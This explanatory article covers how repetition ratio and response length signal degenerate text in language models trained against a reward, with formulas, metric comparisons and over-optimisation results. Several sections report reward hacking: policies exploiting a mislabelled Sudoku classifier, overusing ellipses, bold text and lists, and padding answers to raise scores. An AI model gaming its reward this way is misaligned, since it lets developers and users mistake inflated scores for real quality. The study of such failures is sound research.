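# Repetition ratio and response length as signs of degenerate text in language models trained against a reward

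## Training against a reward, and how the text can degenerate

Researchers track the repetition ratio and length of a language model's responses when they train it against a reward, which is a score that the training tries to increase. The repetition ratio is the share of a text that duplicates something earlier in it. Length is the number of tokens, the word pieces that a model reads and writes. During such training, responses often grow longer and sometimes fill with repeated text. Degenerate generation is output that has lost its content through looping, padding or collapse to a near-empty answer.

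In 2025 an AI agent in the code editor Cursor, running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, got stuck repeating itself in the middle of a user's request. *Lempel-Ziv Penalty* (Ginart, Kodali and colleagues, 2025) includes a screenshot of the incident in its appendix as evidence that looping (repeating the same passage without reaching an end) still happens in leading commercial products, though not often. In a more famous case that August, Gemini failed several times to fix a coding bug and then wrote "I am a disgrace" 86 times, according to PC Gamer's *Google's Gemini AI tells a Redditor it's cautiously optimistic*. Logan Kilpatrick, a product lead at Google, called it an "annoying infinite looping bug". A user's bug report from December 2025, *Gemini3 infinite loop* (2025), shows the next generation of the model cycling through "I'll submit", "I'll write", "I'll confirm" and "Done".

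*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) describes an older and quite different failure. Researchers at OpenAI trained language models to summarise Reddit posts, using a score that predicted which summary a person would prefer. As an experiment, they trained one model much too hard against an early version of that score. When a 28-year-old man's post asked whether he was too old to take up gymnastics, the model's summary began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby" and ended in a misspelt, obscene plea for a change of policy. Its summaries of posts about a broken fridge and a roommate's rent used nearly the same words, with "stubbornly", "negatively effecting" and "pls halp" in each. The summaries still gave the rough gist of the posts.

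Phrases repeat from one of these summaries to the next, but hardly any repeat within a single summary. A count of duplicates within each answer would therefore be near zero, while the same count on a long Gemini loop would be close to its maximum.

### The training loop

A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and the probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The policy is the model in training, viewed as a rule that assigns probabilities to responses. In each round of training, the policy receives a new prompt and samples a response, a scorer gives the response a number, and an update to the model's weights makes high-scoring responses more probable and low-scoring ones less so. OpenAI's 2020 summarization project used one million rounds, each with one summary and one score, according to the company's own account, *Learning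 to summarize with human feedback*.

The whole response usually gets a single score at the end, which doesn't show which tokens contributed to it. If a good answer also contains a paragraph of padding, the update can make the padding more probable along with the rest.

Where does the score come from? For tasks without a checkable answer, developers train a second model, the reward model, on comparisons. A person sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one; Stiennon and colleagues released 64,832 such judgements. The reward model is a language model with an added output layer that produces a single number r for each response, and the training fits these numbers to the human choices through the Bradley-Terry formula:

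P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))]

The right-hand side depends only on the difference r(A) − r(B). Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. Fitting adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible. The formula does not include their reasons. A labeller who chose the longer summary because it covered more leaves the same record as one who chose it because it looked thorough.

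A verifiable reward needs no second model because a program computes the score. In mathematics, the rule can be as simple as the one in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), which gives 1 if the final answer is equivalent to the known correct one and 0 otherwise. For code, the program runs unit tests. This kind of check has no learned bias toward long or confident prose, but it scores only the result. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that a checker that tests only the final answer cannot distinguish sound reasoning from a lucky guess with invented steps. Such a checker also doesn't penalize repetition, so a correct answer scores 1 whether it follows ten lines of reasoning or ten pages that repeat the same steps.

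### The objective and its optimum

Developers rarely maximise the score alone. They keep a frozen copy of the model from before reward training, the reference model, and charge the policy for moving away from it. The measure of distance is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence: sample responses from the policy, take the logarithm of the policy's probability divided by the reference model's probability for each, and average. The result is zero when the two models agree exactly, and its unit is the nat. With a coefficient β that sets the price, the objective becomes:

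maximise: average reward − β × KL(policy, reference)

Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the KL penalty. It discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and it keeps responses similar to those the reward model was trained on, where its scores are most likely to be reliable.

This objective has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, take as their starting point. For a given prompt, the best possible policy assigns each response y the probability

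(1/Z) × (reference probability of y) × exp(r(y)/β)

where Z is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to one. The proof is short. Call this distribution the optimum. Substituting it into the objective and rearranging turns the objective into β log Z − β × KL(policy, optimum). The first term does not depend on the policy, and the second is largest when the KL divergence is zero, which happens only when the policy equals the optimum.

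Suppose that a padded answer scores one point more than a plain answer, and that the reference model writes the padded one a thousand times less often. With β = 1, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the padded answer by e, about 2.7, so padding remains rare. With β = 0.1, the factor is e to the tenth power, about 22,000, and the padded answer becomes about 22 times as common as the plain one. This can happen without any bug in the training code, because the mostly padded policy is optimal for that reward and β.

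Real training only approximates the optimum, and three algorithms account for most of the work on length and repetition.

PPO (proximal policy optimisation) computes the ratio of each token's probability under the new policy to its probability under the policy that generated the sample. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) removes the incentive to push this ratio outside a narrow band around 1, so that one update cannot move the policy far. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) describes how PPO in practice also relies on a learned value function, a network that estimates the expected score. The update then depends on how far the response's score is above or below that estimate.

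*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which replaces the value function with a group of sampled responses to the same prompt, 64 in that work. GRPO subtracts the group's average score from each response's score and divides by the standard deviation, so responses above the average gain probability and those below lose it. The way it averages over tokens also treats long and short responses differently, and is itself a suspected cause of degeneration.

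DPO (direct preference optimisation) rearranges the closed-form solution to express the reward of a response as β times the log-ratio of its policy probability to its reference probability, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. This term cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula, so Rafailov and colleagues could train the policy directly on the human comparisons, without a separate reward model or sampling during training.

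### Over-optimisation

The proxy reward is the score the policy trains on, and the true reward is the quality that score is supposed to represent. Over-optimisation begins when the proxy reward keeps rising but the true reward starts to fall. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, distinguishes this from overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples and does worse on new ones by the same measure. An over-optimised policy does earn higher proxy scores, on new prompts as well as old, but those scores no longer track the true reward.

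The misspelt summaries come from an early demonstration by Stiennon and colleagues, who trained policies with different values of β so that they ended up at different distances from the starting model. Labellers then compared each policy's summaries with ones written by people. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With further optimisation, human preference for them fell behind the reward model's predictions and then dropped, until the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human judgement. The gymnastics summary comes from a policy at a KL divergence of 250.

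Charting this curve in detail takes a great many human judgements, which are expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human judges with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, called the gold model, and treated its scores as the true ones. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained smaller proxy reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They trained the policy against a proxy only, but scored its responses with both the proxy and the gold model.

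The proxy score kept rising. The gold score rose, peaked and fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and a and b for constants fitted to each setting, the gold score under reinforcement learning followed

gold score = d × (a − b log d)

On this curve the peak lies at d = exp(a/b − 1), and the gain is gone once d reaches e times that value, where the KL divergence is about 7.4 times what it was at the peak. The group also tested best-of-n sampling, which leaves the policy unchanged, draws n responses from it and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The curve for best-of-n was d × (a − b × d), with its own constants. They chose that form using data up to n = 1,000 and then checked it at n = 60,000, so it was a prediction and not only a fit. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n for a similar effect, so the distance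 is a poor measure for comparing methods.

Larger proxy models and more comparisons raised the gold score and reduced its later decline. Policy size had surprisingly little effect, with policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaking at almost the same distance. The gold score at any given distance was the same with or without the KL penalty, so the penalty acted like stopping the training early. Gao and colleagues caution that this finding may be sensitive to the training settings, but it gives some reason to doubt that a larger β alone would stop a policy from padding its responses.

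They also discuss what kind of error the proxy makes. If the proxy were the true reward plus well-behaved random noise, selecting for a high proxy score would partly select for noise, but the true reward would keep rising, only more slowly than the proxy. Since the gold score eventually fell, such noise cannot fully explain the result. A proxy that consistently gives too much reward for some feature of the text could cause such a fall. Length is an obvious candidate, although the experiment did not test for it.

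These results date from the GPT-3 generation of models, and later work has found the same pattern in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement-learning curve to DPO and related methods, using GPT-4's verdicts in place of the gold score. The curve fitted well even though those methods have no separate reward model to exploit. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the gold-model design with a 70-billion-parameter judge and modern proxies of up to 4 billion parameters. They asked how far from the reference a policy can usefully go, given the number of comparisons M behind its reward model. In both their theory and their measurements, the achievable gain was roughly proportional to the square root of log M or of the KL budget, whichever was smaller.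 More comparisons therefore push the turning point back, but the useful budget grows only logarithmically, by about 0.7 nats each time the number of comparisons doubles.

### What rising length and repetition might mean

Length and repetition are often the first things people notice in over-optimised text. OpenAI reported that its summarisers converged on the longest length the task allowed, because the labellers tended to prefer longer summaries. Lambert's *Lecture 9*, from a 2026 course on this kind of training, lists repetition among the signs of over-optimisation in early chat models and gives the word "Javascript" over and over as its example. A reward model can also give duplicated text a higher score. When Stiennon and colleagues compared the scores for a post's title and the same title written twice, their larger reward model scored the doubled title higher in about 42% of cases,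 compared with 15% for the smaller one.

Researchers disagree about why reward training produces longer or more repetitive text, and their explanations can be sorted by how they relate to the closed-form optimum. Some point to the reward term, arguing that reward models overvalue length and that longer answers are therefore a form of reward hacking. Others blame the gap between the formula and the algorithms that approximate it, especially the arithmetic in GRPO. A third explanation starts from the reference probability, because language models loop even without reward training. Ginart and colleagues found that looping was worst in open reasoning models when sampling was nearly deterministic. The reward may also be right to favor length, since longer answers can be more complete and a model needs space to work through a hard problem.

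If responses grow longer mostly because the reward overvalues length, developers should treat the rising curve as a warning and correct for it, but if the extra length is useful work, the same correction makes the model worse. A loop is bad text whatever the reason for the extra length. However, sampling settings can cause one as easily as the reward can, and neither the Cursor screenshot nor Kilpatrick's post establishes which caused Gemini's loop.

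## How repetition and length are measured

Most measures of repetition begin by listing a text's n-grams, the runs of n consecutive tokens in it. A text of T tokens has T − n + 1 of them, because one starts at every position that still has enough tokens after it. The repetition ratio, or rep-n, is the share of n-grams that duplicate an earlier one:

rep-n = 1 − (different n-grams ÷ all n-grams)

*Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* (Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues, 2019) uses this formula and calls it seq-rep-n. It gives zero when no n-gram occurs twice and approaches 1 as a text goes on repeating itself. Many papers report the complement, distinct-n, which is the number of different n-grams divided by the total, or 1 − rep-n. Tables do not always label the two clearly. For example, *FOCUS & RePAIR* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) prints rep-n as a percentage in columns headed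 "Unique n-gram", where a lower number means less repetition.

### What a loop scores

Four copies of a phrase of five different tokens make a text of 20 tokens. It contains 17 four-grams, but only five distinct ones, because a four-gram can start at any of the five positions in the phrase before the pattern repeats. Its rep-4 is therefore 12/17, or 0.71. This is well below 1, even though the text only loops, because the formula counts the first copy as original, and that copy is a quarter of the text. With 100 copies, rep-4 would be 0.99.

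The choice of n matters a good deal because single tokens, such as commas and the word "the", recur in any text. Welleck and colleagues also reported a token-level measure of how often the next token has already appeared within a fixed stretch before it. Human text scored 0.487 on this measure, and a standard model scored 0.627 when it always chose its most probable next token (greedy decoding). Rep-4 separated the two much more clearly, with scores of 0.006 for the human text and 0.442 for the same model.

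A larger n makes it harder to detect a loop that changes slightly on each pass. Suppose the first token of the five-token phrase is a step number that goes up by one each time. Every four-gram that includes the number is then new, so rep-4 for the four copies drops from 0.71 to 0.18, while rep-2 is 0.47. None of these counts can detect a model repeating a point in different words.

Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models from a Feature Perspective*, tested several measures on ordinary chat answers to which they had added repetition. In 4,500 samples they repeated a group of one, two or five tokens from some point onward, and in another 1,000 they repeated the whole answer so that it appeared five times. Their n-gram rate differed by 0.95 between the fivefold answers and the originals. The gap was 0.4 for normalised entropy, which measures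 how evenly a text uses different tokens, and only 0.1 for Self-BLEU, which measures how much each segment overlaps with the others. They chose n = 1, partly because normal text scored so close to zero at higher n that there was little to analyse. A near-zero score for normal text is an advantage when looking for loops in a training run, so their choice may not suit that purpose.

Their n-gram rate also differs from rep-n because it counts every copy of a repeated n-gram, including the first. An answer written out five times therefore scores close to 1 on their measure and about 0.80 on rep-n. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) multiply distinct-2, distinct-3 and distinct-4 and subtract the product from 1. The 20-token loop scores 0.98 on that scale and 0.71 on rep-4. A threshold chosen for one formula is therefore of little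 use with another, even when both papers call the result "repetition".

### Other ways to measure the same loop

Fu, Lam and colleagues (2020), in *A Theoretical Analysis of the Repetition Problem in Text Generation*, report rep-n alongside two other measures. Rep-w is the share of tokens that already occurred among the w tokens before them. It detects local repetition, but with a wide window it also counts a lot of ordinary grammatical repetition. Rep-r is the share of tokens that belong to a two-token sequence found elsewhere in the same text. It needs no choice of n or w, and it counts both the first copy and later copies, which raises its value. Fu and colleagues measured 0.590 for rep-w, 0.733 for rep-n and 0.917 for rep-r on text that a language model generated with greedy decoding.

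Which text looks worse can also depend on the measure. When Fu and colleagues restricted sampling to the ten most probable tokens, rep-w and rep-n were slightly higher than with forty (0.251 against 0.235, and 0.195 against 0.188), but rep-r was slightly lower (0.348 against 0.363). Differences this small on any one measure are weak evidence that one setting produces more repetitive text than another.

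The longest-repeated-substring ratio is the length of the longest passage that occurs at least twice, divided by the length of the text. It is good at detecting one long paragraph that a model has repeated, but it doesn't count shorter repeats, however many there are. The ratio also depends on whether the two passages may overlap, so the convention needs to be stated. In the 20-token loop, tokens 1 to 15 are identical to tokens 6 to 20, so the ratio is 0.75 if overlap is allowed and 0.50 if it is not. Tanaka-Ishii (2026), in *Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language*, cautions that statistics built on the longest repeat are numerically unstable in texts of finite length, which is unsurprising because they depend on a single pair of passages.

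Lee and colleagues observe that a looping text usually has one dominant phrase, so they measure coverage, the share of the text that the phrase's occurrences account for. To find the phrase, they take the most frequent n-gram at each length from 4 to 16 and use the most common gap between its occurrences to recover the full repeated segment. The coverage-based repetition rate (CREP) is the percentage of texts in which coverage reaches 30%. A text that repeats many different phrases a few times each can have a high rep-n without counting toward CREP, because no single phrase covers 30% of it.

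Huang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *RAP*, also use the term "repetition ratio", but for a different quantity from rep-n. Their ratio counts characters in passages that repeat back to back, with at most spaces or punctuation between the copies. It is the length of the repeated material, excluding its first occurrence, divided by the length of the text. In their worked example, a model lists the currencies of Panama as the Panamanian Balboa, then the United States Dollar twice, followed by six full stops. The second "United States Dollar" has 20 characters and there are five extra full stops, so the ratio is 25 out of 67 characters, or 0.373.

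Huang and colleagues use this ratio to discount a task score, multiplying it by (1 − ratio)³, which lowers the score for the fully correct answer about Panama from 100% to 24.63%. Because their method counts characters, it can find a loop inside a long string without spaces, which a word-based count would treat as a single word. However, it misses a paragraph that is repeated after other text, and its rule for runs of five or more punctuation marks or spaces would also catch the ruled line in a plain-text table.

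Compression is a more general test because it requires no choice of n and detects repeats of many lengths at once. Programs such as gzip replace a string that has occurred before with a pointer to the earlier copy, so repetitive text shrinks more. The compression ratio is the original size divided by the compressed size, and a higher ratio means more redundancy. However, gzip can only match text within about the previous 32,000 characters, and the file's fixed overhead distorts the ratio for very short answers.

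The table shows the main measures for the five-token loop, first alone and then after 80 non-repeating tokens. Values for the character-based ratio assume that all tokens are the same length.

| Measure | What it counts | Loop alone | After 80 other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| rep-4 | four-grams that duplicate an earlier one | 0.71 | 0.12 |
| 1 − product of distinct-2, -3 and -4 | duplicates at three sizes combined | 0.98 | 0.35 |
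| rep-w, with w = 16 | tokens seen in the previous 16 | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| rep-r | tokens in any repeated pair | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| Longest repeated substring (overlap allowed) | the longest passage that occurs twice | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| Coverage, counting each token once | tokens in the dominant phrase | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| Back-to-back ratio | adjacent copies after the first | 0.75 | 0.15 |

### Loops at the end of a response

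All of these measures can miss a loop in a longer response, as the last column of the table shows. The response now has 97 four-grams, and the loop still contributes 12 duplicates, so rep-4 is 12/97, or 0.12. Coverage is 0.20, which is below the 30% line. A reader would see at once that the response had got stuck, but its whole-response scores would look fairly normal.

The more ordinary text comes before a loop, the longer the loop must run to reach a given rep-4 score. After 80 ordinary tokens, a five-token loop must run for 93 tokens, or nearly 19 copies, to bring rep-4 to 0.5. After 8,000 ordinary tokens, which is not unusual for a model reasoning through a hard problem, it must run for 8,013 tokens, or about 1,600 copies. If the response hits the token limit before then, a threshold of 0.5 misses the loop.

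Scoring a window of final tokens separately fixes this problem. In the 100-token example, rep-4 over the last 20 tokens is 0.71 again. Over the last 50 it is 0.26, because that window also includes 30 ordinary tokens. The window must be short enough for a recent loop to fill most of it, but long enough to hold at least two copies of the repeated passage. For example, a 600-token paragraph that repeats in full produces no duplicates inside a 512-token window.

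*What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026) measured repeated passages in text that models generated without a conventional chat prompt, and found a mean length of 186 characters. That is under 50 tokens at roughly four characters per token, so a window of a few hundred tokens would hold several copies of a typical passage. Some loops will be longer, so it makes sense to use two window sizes. Sliding the window along the whole response and keeping the highest score also catches a model that loops for a while and then recovers, and shows roughly where the loop starts.

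### Rare loops and batch averages

Averaging over responses hides loops. Suppose 2% of the responses in a batch have a repetition ratio of 0.97 and the other 98% have a ratio of 0.03. The mean is 0.02 × 0.97 + 0.98 × 0.03 ≈ 0.049, the same as if every response were slightly repetitive, with a ratio of 0.049. The median hides the loops entirely because it stays at 0.03.

It is better to report the share of responses above a threshold. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) flags a response when its rep-4 is at least 0.5 and it has at least eight four-grams, which means at least 11 tokens. Without the minimum length, a single accidental duplicate would be enough to flag a response with only two four-grams. Shorter responses are never flagged but still count in the total, so a policy that collapsed into near-empty answers would have a flagged share near zero. The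 0.5 threshold is a judgement. It catches responses in which at least half of the four-grams are duplicates, but misses milder padding.

Stolzenburg, Golde and colleagues (2026), in *news-crawler-LM*, used a much stricter threshold. They trained a small model to extract news articles from web pages and reported the share of outputs with a five-gram repetition ratio below 0.1, which rose from 7.8% for the starting model to 76.7% after training. They also plotted the share of outputs below every possible threshold, which shows whether a result depends on the threshold chosen. A training log could record the same information as the share of outputs above, say, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5.

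The mean and the share can move in opposite directions. Lee and colleagues pruned a Llama model, removing part of its network to reduce the computation needed to run it. When they added a method called ScaleGrad to its retraining, mean rep-4 fell from 9.99% to 9.69%, while the share, CREP, rose from 7.3% to 7.8%.

Repetitive outputs can also account for most of a model's decline in performance even when they are a small share of its outputs. Zhao and colleagues trained models with DPO to reconstruct a text from another model's internal activations. One of these models became worse at recovering factual details from Wikipedia passages after training. About 13% of its outputs were repetitive enough to flag, and they accounted for about 70% of the decline.

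Papers often omit how they combine repetition measurements across responses. Huang and colleagues divide the total number of repeated characters in all responses by the total length of all responses, so longer responses count for more. If 99 clean answers run to 320 tokens each and one loop runs to 32,000, the pooled ratio is about 0.50, while the average of the 100 separate ratios is about 0.01. The pooled ratio measures the share of generated text that was wasted. The average is closer to what a user would experience, and the share of responses above a threshold is closer still.

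Measuring rare events also requires large samples. If 2% of responses loop, a batch of 64 has about a 27% chance of containing no loops, and a batch of 200 has nearly a 2% chance. *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* found degenerate text in 6.8% of generations overall, ranging from 1.9% for DeepSeek models to 10.3% for Qwen. Sampling settings also affect the measurement. The unpruned Llama model that Lee and colleagues tested had a CREP of 5.9% with ordinary sampling and 26.6% with greedy decoding, so a comparison between two checkpoints is fair only if both used the same settings.

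Direct sampling is impractical for events much rarer than this, so Eshra and colleagues search in stages. They generate prompts from a fixed random process, keep those with the most repetitive or longest responses, and explore variations of them. They then multiply the proportions of prompts kept at each stage to estimate the final event's probability. The search took as few as 200 evaluations. The probabilities apply only to their artificial prompts, and the group warns against reading them as rates for real use.

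### Comparing like with like

Rep-n rises with length even if the writing stays the same. Tanaka-Ishii's derivation shows why. Let p(w) be the probability that a particular n-gram w appears at a given position. Two positions then hold the same n-gram with probability S, the sum of p(w)² over all possible n-grams. A text with T n-grams has about T²/2 pairs of positions, so while duplicates are rare, their expected number is about S × T²/2. Dividing by T gives

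rep-n ≈ S × T / 2

Under this approximation, which treats positions as independent, doubling the length doubles the repetition ratio. If a policy's answers grow from 500 tokens to 1,000 during training, rep-4 might rise from 1% to 2% without the style becoming more repetitive. In ordinary prose, the longest-repeated-substring ratio tends to fall as the text gets longer, because the longest repeat grows more slowly than the text.

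Long human texts also contain repetition. In *The Hermit of Far End*, a novel of about 587,000 characters, Tanaka-Ishii found repeated blocks of up to nearly 60 characters. Because the number of repeats depends heavily on length, she compared texts from GPT models with human texts sampled to match their lengths, 100 in each group.

Matching lengths is harder in a training run, where length is one of the things that change. Cutting every response to its first 500 tokens makes the comparison fair but throws away the part where loops tend to develop. Scoring fixed-size windows along the whole response avoids both problems. Another approach corrects the count itself. For instructions whose answers vary in length, Lee and colleagues use expected-adjusted distinctness, which divides the number of different tokens in a text by the number that random drawing would produce:

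V × (1 − (1 − 1/V)^C)

V is the size of the vocabulary in use and C is the number of tokens in the text. With V = 10,000, a random text of 100 tokens would have 99.5 different tokens on average, and one of 10,000 tokens would have 6,321. The plain ratio of different tokens to all tokens therefore falls from 0.995 to 0.632 just because the text is longer, and the correction removes this effect. The corrected ratio counts single tokens, so it is a better guide to variety of vocabulary than to loops.

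The repetition ratio depends on the kind of text as much as on its length. Under greedy decoding, Fu and colleagues measured a rep-n of 0.033 in translated sentences and 0.733 in open-ended text. Some formats also require repetition. Code repeats its syntax, a table repeats its column structure, and a proof by cases may restate the same condition in every case. In Stolzenburg and colleagues' example, the structured output includes the article's opening in both a summary field and a full-text field, so even a perfect extraction would score as repetitive.

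The useful baseline for a repetition ratio is human text of the same kind and length, split into tokens by the same tokeniser. For Wikipedia articles, Lee and colleagues report human scores of 1.10% on rep-4 and 0.24% on rep-6. Their most heavily corrected Llama model scored 0.82% on rep-4, below the human figure. Reducing repetition further would mean avoiding phrases that a person would naturally reuse, so zero is the wrong target. A policy's repetition ratio can also rise during training simply because it learns to write more code or tables, and comparing ratios within each type of prompt will show when this has happened.

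### Sameness across responses

All the scores so far measure repetition within a single response, so they would not detect a policy reusing the same phrases in responses to different prompts, as happened in the over-optimised Reddit summaries.

Measuring sameness requires comparing responses to different inputs. The strictest measure, which Zhao and colleagues use, is the share of responses that are identical to the response for some other input, ignoring capital letters and spacing. Over four rounds of DPO on a Mistral model, the share of internally repetitive outputs rose from 0.3% to 55.5% and mean length grew from 26 to 47 words, but the share of duplicate outputs never exceeded 0.3%. The model had begun to repeat itself within responses, but the repeated text still depended on the input. Its overall score for recovering information also improved, from 0.473 to 0.587.

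Exact matching would also have missed the Reddit summaries, which shared phrases but were not identical. A looser test is to join all the responses and compute one compression ratio or rep-n for the whole collection. Shaib, Elazar and colleagues (2024) did this in *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text* after replacing each word with its part of speech, so that the measure would detect repeated sentence patterns even when the words differed. The pattern "adjective noun and adjective noun" appeared 83 times in 500 film summaries by the model OLMo-7B.

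A compression ratio computed over a pooled collection can easily mix repetition within a text with repetition across texts, as one result from Shaib and colleagues shows. When OLMo-7B generated texts from only a start-of-text marker, the ratio was 5.81 with default sampling and 702.8 with greedy decoding. Greedy decoding from the same starting point produces the same text every time, so the second collection was presumably one text copied many times, and its ratio can't show whether that text was itself repetitive. Shaib and colleagues also note that longer texts are more likely to contain a template by chance, and they divide the number of templates by the number of words to compare models.

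In GRPO training, the responses in a group all answer the same prompt, and correct solutions to the same equation will share many lines. High overlap is more worrying between answers to unrelated prompts, because within a group it may only mean that the problem has one standard solution.

### Measuring length

Length is usually measured in tokens during training, because the token limit and the amount of computation both depend on them. Zhao and colleagues count words and Huang and colleagues count characters, and neither converts exactly into tokens, since different models split text differently. For models that write out their reasoning before the answer, it has to be clear whether the count includes the reasoning.

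The mean length is the total number of tokens divided by the number of responses. Half of the responses are at or below the median length, and 95% are at or below the 95th percentile. When all three rise together, responses in general are getting longer. When the mean and the 95th percentile rise but the median stays the same, the increase comes from a minority of very long responses, which are worth checking for loops.

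The token limit distorts mean response length when some responses loop without end, because those responses always run to the limit. Suppose a policy finishes 95 of 100 responses at 1,000 tokens each and loops on the other five. The mean length is 1,150 tokens under a limit of 4,000 and 2,550 under a limit of 32,000, while the median is 1,000 in both cases. A jump in mean length may therefore reflect only a change to the limit, with no change in the policy.

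The limit can also hide growth in length. When many responses already reach it, the mean levels off even though the policy would produce longer responses without the limit. Once more than 5% of responses reach the limit, the 95th percentile equals the limit and is no longer informative. Excluding the unfinished responses biases the mean downward because it removes the longest ones.

Length figures should come with the truncation share, the percentage of responses that the length limit cuts off before they end. If mean length is flat and the truncation share is rising, the responses are still getting longer.

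When a program can check the answers, it helps to measure length separately for correct and incorrect responses. The table shows an invented policy at three checkpoints on the same problems.

| Checkpoint | Correct answers | Mean length, correct | Mean length, incorrect | Mean length, all | Tokens per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 1,000 | 3,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| B | 80% | 1,000 | 3,000 | 1,400 | 1,750 |
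| C | 80% | 1,000 | 8,000 | 2,400 | 3,000 |

Between A and B, the overall mean falls by 30% because the policy gets more problems right and its correct responses are shorter than its incorrect ones. Neither correct nor incorrect responses become shorter. Between B and C, the mean rises by 71% while accuracy stays the same, and all of the growth is in incorrect responses. Someone who saw only the mean length could wrongly conclude that the policy first learned to be concise and then learned to think for longer.

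The last column divides all the tokens the policy generated, including those in failed attempts, by the number of correct answers. This equals mean length divided by accuracy, so a policy that writes twice as much to solve twice as many problems keeps the same figure. The measure is best read alongside accuracy, because a policy that gives up at once on hard problems can look efficient, and when accuracy is close to zero, one extra success changes the figure enormously. It also doesn't show how much of a rise in reward is due to length. Measuring that takes separate tools such as length-controlled win rates, which compare models while adjusting for the length of their answers.

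In mathematics the final answer usually comes last, so a response cut off by the length limit has no answer to check and is scored as incorrect, even if its reasoning was sound. This partly accounts for the familiar pattern in which incorrect responses are longer. It is therefore better to separate responses into correct, finished but incorrect, and truncated than to split them only by correctness. Within the truncated group, rep-4 over the final few hundred tokens helps to distinguish responses that were looping from those that were still making progress. Raising the limit may allow some of the latter to reach a correct answer, but it will mostly make the loops longer.

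## The case that the learned reward is the cause

The most direct explanation for long or repetitive answers is that they receive high rewards. If a reward model gives longer answers higher scores, a policy trained against it will write longer answers, even if the training algorithm works perfectly and the starting model had no such tendency. If the reward model doesn't penalise repetition, the policy can repeat itself without lowering its score. Ordinary testing can miss both faults because developers test a reward model on responses like those it learned from, while training moves the policy toward responses that score unusually well, which may not resemble the tested ones.

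*Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation* (Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2022) traces such faults to two sources. The human judgements can contain a misleading correlation, which can come from a systematic labelling mistake or from the choice of examples. The language model can also produce text unlike anything in the reward model's training data, and the reward model's scores for that text may be close to arbitrary.

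### Correlations in the human judgements

Text quality is hard to measure exactly, so Pang and colleagues began with Sudoku, where a program can check every answer. A small model received the start of a grid as a string of digits and had to complete it. Its reward was a classifier's estimate of the probability that the grid was valid. The classifier learned from a million grids, half labelled valid and half labelled invalid, but 500 of those labelled valid were invalid. Those 500 were the only grids in the data that ended in 7.

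The classifier labelled 99.3% of held-out grids correctly, but it also accepted all 1,000 of a fresh set of invalid grids that ended in 7. Soon after training against it began, the share of the policy's grids that ended in 7 rose to around 85%. The average reward passed 0.8, but fewer than 15% of the grids were valid. A model trained only to imitate the grids labelled valid, including the 500 mislabelled ones, got 74.7% right. Mislabelling 0.05% of the data therefore did little harm to imitation, but it led the policy trained on the reward to produce mostly invalid grids, because reward training reinforces whatever the classifier overrates.

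Something similar happened in translation without any planted errors. Expert annotators had marked the mistakes in a set of Chinese-to-English translations, and Pang and colleagues trained a scorer to predict whether each token was free of error. The annotators had found nothing wrong with 98.3% of the ellipses ("..."), so the scorer gave an ellipsis close to the maximum reward. During training, the share of translations containing an ellipsis rose above three-quarters. BLEU, a measure of n-gram overlap with a human translation, was 23.1 before reward training and never exceeded 21.0 afterward in any run. In another run the overrated token was "conduct", and the policy produced a translation in which a newspaper had been able to "conduct the military information". All these runs used a KL penalty with β = 0.1.

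Modern reward models are just as easy to mislead. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) removed every comparison involving bold text or lists from a preference dataset, then added a few pairs of answers that were identical except that the preferred one used bold text or a list. Without the added pairs, an 8-billion-parameter reward model favoured the version with a list 51% of the time, close to chance. This rose to 71.5% when such pairs made up 0.14% of the data, and to 77.5% when they made up 0.7%. For bold text, adding 0.7% raised the rate from 57.5% to 88%. Policies trained against a reward model with both biases used more bold text and more lists. The effect was larger under PPO and repeated rounds of DPO, which score the policy's newest answers, than under a single round of DPO.

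The planted pairs teach the bias efficiently because the two answers differ in no other way. In ordinary data a longer answer usually differs from a shorter one in other ways too, so a bias toward length may take more examples to learn. Such examples are plentiful. In about 50,000 conversations from the public comparison site Chatbot Arena, Zhang and colleagues found that the answers people preferred averaged 192 words and the rejected ones 160. The gap was wider in a benchmark judged by GPT-4, at 325 words against 239. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work by Prasann Singhal and others that found the same correlation in preference datasets.

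Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, trained three reward models on comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness, and all three gave longer answers higher scores on average. The table shows the rank correlations between length and score, and the mean length of each policy's answers before and after PPO. The lengths are probably in characters, since some exceed the 512-token limit on output.

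| Starting model | Correlation of reward with length | Mean length before PPO | Mean length after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
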